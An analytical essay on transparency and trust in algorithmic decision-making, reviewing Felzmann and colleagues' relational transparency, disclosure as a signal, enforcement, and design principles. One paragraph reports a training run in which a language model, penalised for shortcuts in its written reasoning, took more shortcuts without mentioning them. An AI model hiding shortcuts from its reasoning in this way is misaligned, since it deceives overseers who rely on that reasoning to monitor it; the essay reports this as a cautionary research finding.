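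### Verifiability and performativity

User experiments usually treat an explanation as information and test its effect on one person. Felzmann and colleagues also draw on Albu and Flyverbom (2019), who reviewed research on transparency in organisations and found two approaches to it. In one, which they call verifiability, an organisation is transparent if it releases information about what it does. A shopping mall would meet this standard by announcing at the entrance that it uses facial recognition to track shoppers. Despite the approach's name, a shopper who read the sign still could not verify what the mall does with the images.

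The other approach, performativity, treats disclosure as a social practice. Albu and Flyverbom cite Edward Snowden's disclosures about secret surveillance by the United States. The public focused on the content, but other professionals had helped select and present the material with particular aims in mind. This matters even when everyone is sincere, because any disclosure involves choosing what to include and how to present it.

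Such choices can mislead even when every statement is true. Felzmann and colleagues found that Google's privacy policy gave a detailed and partly very user-friendly description of the types of data the company collected, but was extremely vague about what it used the data for. They write that the selective disclosure "seems designed" to hide the scope of that use. They do not quote the policy, and it is difficult to infer a company's intentions from a text. Google's lawyers may have wanted to keep future uses open. The user would be equally uninformed either way, so the criticism does not depend on the motive.

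Research on Facebook's advertising provides firmer evidence. Facebook told users why they were seeing a particular advertisement, but these explanations gave them an incorrect understanding of how advertisers targeted them, according to Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, a summary of a study by Athanasios Andreou and others. The researchers also warned that a malicious advertiser could use a common attribute to hide that it was targeting a sensitive one. For example, an advertiser looking for people with a certain illness might also require that they own a smartphone, and the explanation might then mention only the phone.

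Albu and Flyverbom's review found that studies of verifiability tend to report benefits for organisations, such as greater trust, while some studies of performativity show how transparency can undermine trust. These findings do not settle which approach is right, because researchers who look for unintended consequences are more likely to find them, and an organisation can gain trust by disclosing selectively. *Behind the Feed* (2026) suggests a way to describe such disclosures without first judging their honesty. It classifies the notices and explanations on social media by where they appear, how much effort they take to reach, how specific they are, and whether users can act on them. An explanation several menus deep with no setting to change would rate poorly on these criteria even if it were accurate.

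A similar problem can arise when the system itself produces the disclosure. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how the model reached its result. In October 2026 Google reported, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, that during one training run it had accidentally applied to this reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not mean that it took fewer. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Felzmann and colleagues did not consider such a case, and the comparison with performative transparency is limited because Google applied the penalty by mistake. But here too, a disclosure came to look better without showing that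 the model's conduct had improved, and anyone who relied on the written reasoning alone could have been misled.

### Too much information and no alternative

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limitations of transparency and argue that seeing a system is not the same as knowing how it works or being able to govern it. Drawing on them, Felzmann and colleagues point out that a company can release more information than a layperson can sift through. Google and Facebook, for instance, let users download the data the companies hold about them, but the files can be too large for most people to go through and in a format they cannot understand. The GDPR requires information to be concise and intelligible, which seems to rule this out, but Felzmann and colleagues think its wording leaves ample room for interpretation.

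The downloads can still inform the public if someone with the time and skill examines them, even when most users cannot make sense of them. Felzmann and colleagues take this example from a 2018 article in *The Guardian* by Dylan Curran, who had gone through his own files and told readers what he found. This fits a remark by Kemper and Kolkman, quoted in "Transparency you can trust", that algorithms become transparent only through an interested and critical audience. A short explanation for the user therefore cannot replace the full data, because Curran could have done little with a summary.

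Even a user who understands a disclosure may be unable to act on it. Someone whose phone, speaker, email and calendar all come from one company can't easily refuse one use of her data, because her other services may stop working properly if she does. Moving everything to a competitor is costly, and the competitor's products may not work with the devices she already owns. Felzmann and colleagues call such users "locked-in".

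Lock-in also makes user studies harder to interpret, since people may keep using a service they do not trust. One of Eslami's participants accepted Facebook's filtering as "the price I pay to be part of this free thing". A survey might count this person as satisfied, and Facebook would count them as an active user.

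## Disclosure as a sign of trustworthiness

Users often can't understand, check or act on what a provider tells them. Felzmann and colleagues still think disclosure can be valuable, because a provider that discloses also reveals something about itself. Their proposal, relational transparency, treats disclosure as "a signal of trustworthiness and willingness to be accountable". The argument has roughly four steps:

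1. A provider that explains what it does exposes itself to questions and criticism. Disclosure therefore suggests that it is willing to answer for its conduct.
2. Trustworthy providers are willing to answer for their conduct, so disclosure is some evidence of trustworthiness.
3. Users have to weigh this evidence against the provider's record, because a company that has deceived people before may be using disclosure to deceive them again.
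4. Few users can investigate that record or force a large company to answer to them. They need outside institutions to do it.

The third step keeps this from being circular. The loan applicant is supposed to use the bank's disclosure to decide whether to trust the bank, but she has to trust the bank to believe the disclosure. The bank's record gives her a starting opinion that does not come from the disclosure.

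### Where the argument comes from

Felzmann and colleagues draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill for the idea that informing someone has a value apart from the information itself. In their account of her work, providing information can reassure the recipient that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. A loan officer who turns her screen around to show the calculation may reassure an applicant who cannot follow the formula. But a dishonest officer could do the same, so reassurance alone is poor evidence of trustworthiness.

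"Transparency you can trust" draws its account of trust from Annette Baier, Karen Jones and Nancy Potter. On this view, trust is an attitude of optimism. When we rely on others, we assume that they have goodwill towards us, although we are uncertain and they could exploit us. It is responsible to trust someone only if there is enough evidence that they deserve it. Potter treats trustworthiness as a virtue, a stable disposition that shows in how someone behaves over time, so one frank privacy notice is little evidence of it. Felzmann and colleagues cite Shoshana Zuboff, who argues in her history of the large technology companies that their pattern of lies, manipulation and broken commitments contradicts their statements of goodwill and occasional gestures of transparency.

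From this literature Felzmann and colleagues derive four criteria of trustworthiness, which might apply to a bank as follows:

- **Truthfulness:** the bank tells the applicant the real reason for the refusal.
- **Not exploiting vulnerability:** it doesn't use its knowledge that she urgently needs money to sell her a worse loan.
- **Contributing to the expected benefits:** its lending helps people get credit they can repay.
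- **Accepting accountability:** it answers her objections and corrects its mistakes.

Disclosure is direct evidence only of the last of these. A lender could openly advertise an annual interest rate of 900%, answer every question about it truthfully, and make its money from people who can't borrow elsewhere. It would be truthful and accountable but would still exploit them.

Disclosure is incomplete evidence of accountability. *Towards Transparency by Design* adopts Mark Bovens's definition, under which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes an explanation has done only the first part. The paper gives the example of Wikipedia, where the editing history is public but a person or bot that adds false information may never have to justify it or face a sanction. A bank would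 give stronger evidence by admitting an outside auditor whose report it could not suppress.

### When everyone has to disclose

Felzmann and colleagues use the word "signal" informally and give no model of how it works. Some invented figures, which are not theirs, show when disclosure is informative. Suppose that 60 of 100 providers are trustworthy and the law requires no disclosure. Of the trustworthy providers, 90% disclose, and of the others, 30%. That makes 54 trustworthy and 12 untrustworthy providers that disclose, so the probability that a provider that discloses is trustworthy is

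0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 82%.

Of the 34 providers that stay silent, only 6 (about 18%) are trustworthy. Those six may have good reasons for their silence. Felzmann and colleagues point out that machine learning makes some opacity unavoidable, and they advise users to be careful about blaming a provider for it.

The result depends on how much more often trustworthy providers disclose than others do, which here is three times as often, and on how likely the provider was to be trustworthy before it disclosed. If its record is so bad that this chance was only 20%, the same disclosure raises it to about 43%. The customer has learned something, but the provider is still more likely to be untrustworthy than trustworthy.

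If the law makes all 100 providers disclose, 60 of them are still trustworthy, but customers can no longer learn anything about a provider's trustworthiness from whether it discloses. This is a serious problem for an argument about the GDPR, which makes disclosure compulsory.

The content of a compulsory disclosure can still be revealing, as when the nurse learns that her bank marked her down for applying at night. Providers can also do more than the law requires. A bank that lets applicants test its scoring model before they apply, when few competitors do, may still show that it is unusually willing to answer for its decisions. But neither compulsory nor voluntary disclosure helps much if the bank can lie about its criteria without anyone finding out.

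### What enforcement can add

Felzmann and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. Following O'Neill, they accept that accountability can take democratic, corporate, legal, financial or professional forms. They consider the democratic and legal forms especially important because users have so little power over companies. They conclude that whether people can trust what providers disclose will depend on how well the state regulates providers and enforces its rules. Without clear, enforced rules, users have to judge providers for themselves and are easier to mislead.

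The same invented providers show how enforcement could help. In the second case below, the threat of punishment means that 10% of untrustworthy providers disclose instead of 30%. In the last case, a regulator publicly exposes half of the untrustworthy providers, and the figures exclude the ones it exposed.

| Situation | Trustworthy providers that disclose | Others that disclose | Chance that a discloser is trustworthy |
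|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is voluntary | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| Disclosure is voluntary, and a regulator punishes false statements | 54 | 4 | 93% |
| Disclosure is compulsory | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Disclosure is compulsory, and a regulator exposes half of the untrustworthy | 60 | 20 | 75% |

A ban on misleading people therefore makes disclosure a better sign of trustworthiness, because disclosing becomes riskier for dishonest providers and those who do it are more likely to be honest. A duty to inform people weakens the sign, since honest and dishonest providers must then both disclose, and the regulator has to find the dishonest ones itself. Felzmann and colleagues do not separate the two, perhaps because the GDPR contains both. A duty to disclose may still be worth having, since it produces statements that the regulator can check and the applicant can contest, but the evidence of trustworthiness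 then comes mainly from the regulator's work.

This answer also requires the applicant to trust the regulator instead of the bank. That helps in one respect, because journalists and researchers can follow one authority's record more easily than those of thousands of companies. But enforcement can fail, as CK found when the Vienna authorities did not make Dun & Bradstreet tell her more.

Enforcement also doesn't create goodwill, which is part of trust on the account Felzmann and colleagues adopt. A bank that tells the truth only because it fears a fine may be safe to deal with, but the customer is relying on the fine rather than on the bank's goodwill. That may be enough for most purposes, but goodwill matters when no rule covers the case, for example when the bank could tell her about a cheaper loan that she hasn't asked about.

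### Trusting the bank and trusting its model

Another difficulty is that Felzmann and colleagues move between trust in organisations and trust in technical systems. They write about ascribing trustworthiness to "a person, entity, or technical system", and count technical safety, reliable operation and behaviour that matches the stated purpose as evidence that an information system is trustworthy. They also cite the European Commission's expert group on AI, which makes transparency one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI systems. But a credit-scoring model has no goodwill towards applicants and cannot accept responsibility for a refusal.

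One kind of trust can be warranted without the other. An honest bank may use an inaccurate model and admit that the model makes mistakes, in which case the applicant should contest the score. The applicant should avoid a dishonest bank even if its model is excellent, because the bank may use it to find people who will accept bad terms.

For the same reason, most of the user studies cannot settle whether the relational argument is right. Participants were asked about a program or a procedure, such as the museum's art recommender, and not about whether the organisation behind it would answer for its conduct. Felzmann and colleagues claim that providers seem more trustworthy when they appear genuinely willing to be transparent. Kizilcec's experiment, which they cite, offers little support for this because it found no significant overall effect on trust.

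Research on trust in AI often defines trust without reference to goodwill. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, describes trust as, among other things, people's willingness to accept AI and believe its suggestions and decisions. One section heading refers to the "impossibility of interpersonal trust in AI systems". The review assigns 53 papers to trust and explainability, transparency or interpretability, but only five to trust and accountability. Papers in other categories may also discuss accountability, but the difference suggests that researchers have paid much less attention to its link with trust, on which the relational argument depends.

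The argument can be repaired if the system's performance counts as evidence about the provider. In *Towards Transparency by Design*, Felzmann and colleagues assess trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity. By these criteria, if the bank's model often gets things wrong, that counts against the bank's ability, and if the bank knows this and hides it, that counts against its integrity too. They also mention Microsoft's suggestion that AI systems might have a kind of "algorithmic accountability" of their own, but reply that in current practice accountability remains with people and organisations.

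### Nine principles for design

*Towards Transparency by Design* mainly addresses engineers. Felzmann and colleagues model their approach on privacy by design, which Ann Cavoukian developed in the 1990s and the GDPR later made a legal duty. They hope that principles for transparency might enter the law in the same way. They derive nine principles from academic literature and policy and industry reports, and arrange them in three phases.

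| Phase | Principle | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Proactivity | Plan for transparency from the start of development |
| Design | 2. Integration | Document how data, labelling and algorithms contribute to decisions |
| Design | 3. Audience focus | Adapt information to the people affected, the public and regulators |
| Information | 4. Data processing | Explain what data the system uses, how it uses them and where humans intervene |
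| Information | 5. Decision-making standards | State the criteria for decisions and justify them |
| Information | 6. Risk disclosure | Describe risks such as bias, and the measures against them |
| Management | 7. Inspectability | Let qualified outsiders test the system on typical and unusual cases |
| Management | 8. Responsiveness | Answer questions and concerns individually and promptly, and remedy failures |
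| Management | 9. Reporting | Publish regular figures on the system's use, accuracy and outcomes |

Principle 5 takes up Wachter and Mittelstadt's demand that controllers justify their inferences. The three management principles come closest to the relational argument of 2019, because they let outsiders test whether a provider is willing to answer for its system. For principle 8, Felzmann and colleagues recommend a clearly visible phone number or email address for a qualified person instead of a short FAQ or a chatbot. This is a modest demand, but meeting it costs a bank more than publishing a well-written notice alone. The principles do not include technical tools, and Felzmann and colleagues describe them as an aid to reflection. An engineer would still have to decide, for example, how to explain a particular neural network.

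The word "relational" also changes meaning between "Transparency you can trust" and *Towards Transparency by Design*. In the 2019 paper, it describes disclosure as communication whose value depends on the provider's trustworthiness. *Towards Transparency by Design* follows Albert Meijer, who distinguishes transparency as a virtue, a relation and a system. As a virtue, transparency is an organisation's consistent openness. As a relation, it holds between the provider and the recipient of information, and how the recipient understands the information matters as much as the openness. As a system, it is the institutional setting, including the law and ways of enforcing it. A disclosure can therefore be relational in Meijer's sense without being evidence that the provider deserves trust.

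The older argument remains, but its parts now fall under different headings. Potter's stable disposition resembles Meijer's transparency as a virtue, and enforcement belongs to transparency as a system. Felzmann and colleagues apply all three perspectives to social media companies that publish reports on how they remove content. The companies speak of moral responsibility but don't necessarily act accordingly. Users whose posts disappear often don't learn why, and they have little reason to think they can influence the company. The reports also can't change anything without effective ways to hold the companies accountable.

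*Towards Transparency by Design* also acknowledges a danger in the signal. An organisation may gain trust and loyalty simply by offering transparency, and its customers may then stay even if a less transparent competitor has a more accurate system that would serve them better. A bank could be honest and transparent, for example, and still be the wrong choice for a particular borrower.

### How other researchers have used the argument

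The 2019 article's citation count does not measure how many researchers use its relational argument. Even Felzmann and colleagues cite it in their follow-up for more general material, such as its overview of user studies and the point that the link between transparency and trust is contested.

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) makes fuller use of it. The paper is about AI in public services, such as systems that decide on benefits or issue parking fines. It treats transparency as meaningful if it relates to the lives of the people affected, lets them act, and is technically possible to produce. This concept builds partly on the 2019 article, from which the paper quotes the proposal to treat information provision as "communication between technology providers and users". The quotation leaves out the rest of the original sentence, which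 says that assessments of trustworthiness affect the value of the communication.

There may be a good reason to leave it out. A signal of trustworthiness is most useful to someone who can choose whom to deal with, and a resident cannot take her parking fine to another council. Murray-Rust and colleagues quote Amitai Etzioni's remark that "transparency has limited consequences when the choice is nil". The resident needs to be able to contest the fine, or find out that the system is treating other people like her unfairly too.

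Murray-Rust and colleagues also write that Tom van Nuenen and others "picked up" relational transparency. *Transparency for whom?* (2020), by van Nuenen, Ferrer and colleagues, uses the term, but none of its 20 references is to Felzmann and colleagues, so it is doubtful that the 2019 article influenced it. It uses the term for a set of needs that differ between the people involved. In its invented example, a bank declines Denise's application for life insurance within minutes. The engineers look for bias in the data and the model. Her lawyer asks whether the decision was justified, and discovers that the system took account of her membership in a Facebook group about genetic tests for cancer risk. Denise wants to know what data the bank had and how it got them. Murray-Rust and colleagues also cite a later article by van Nuenen and others (2022), but they quote it on the explanations that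 users from different backgrounds need.

Van Nuenen and colleagues nevertheless come close to the 2019 paper's argument when they write that transparency depends on users' trust in its procedures and its promise. They also note that designers sometimes withhold information because they distrust the people who might see it. If so, more trustworthy providers may stay silent than in the invented figures, which would make silence weaker evidence that a provider is untrustworthy.

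In communication studies, Galasso (2026) makes a similar argument. *Communicative Transparency by Design* proposes judging an explanation by the relationship it creates between a platform and its users, based on whether different kinds of users can understand it, whether they can contest the decision, and whether the benefits are fairly distributed. Galasso presents the focus on this relationship as new, although Felzmann and colleagues had described disclosure as communication between provider and user seven years earlier. The criterion of fair distribution adds more to the earlier account. Galasso cites an experiment by Moon, Kim and Jung on short-video platforms, in which transparency features substantially benefited people who knew a lot about algorithms but not those who knew little. A provider's signal may likewise fail to reach the customers who most need to know whether they can trust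 the provider.

Galasso says that the phrase "Transparency by Design" is borrowed and extended. This alone does not show that Galasso drew on the 2020 article, because Felzmann and colleagues took the phrase from earlier work, including Mireille Hildebrandt's.

The concepts that Murray-Rust, van Nuenen and Galasso develop do not depend on whether disclosure is evidence of trustworthiness, so they do not count for or against that inference. They are closer to the question Kemper and Kolkman asked in *Transparent to whom?* about who should be able to understand an algorithm.
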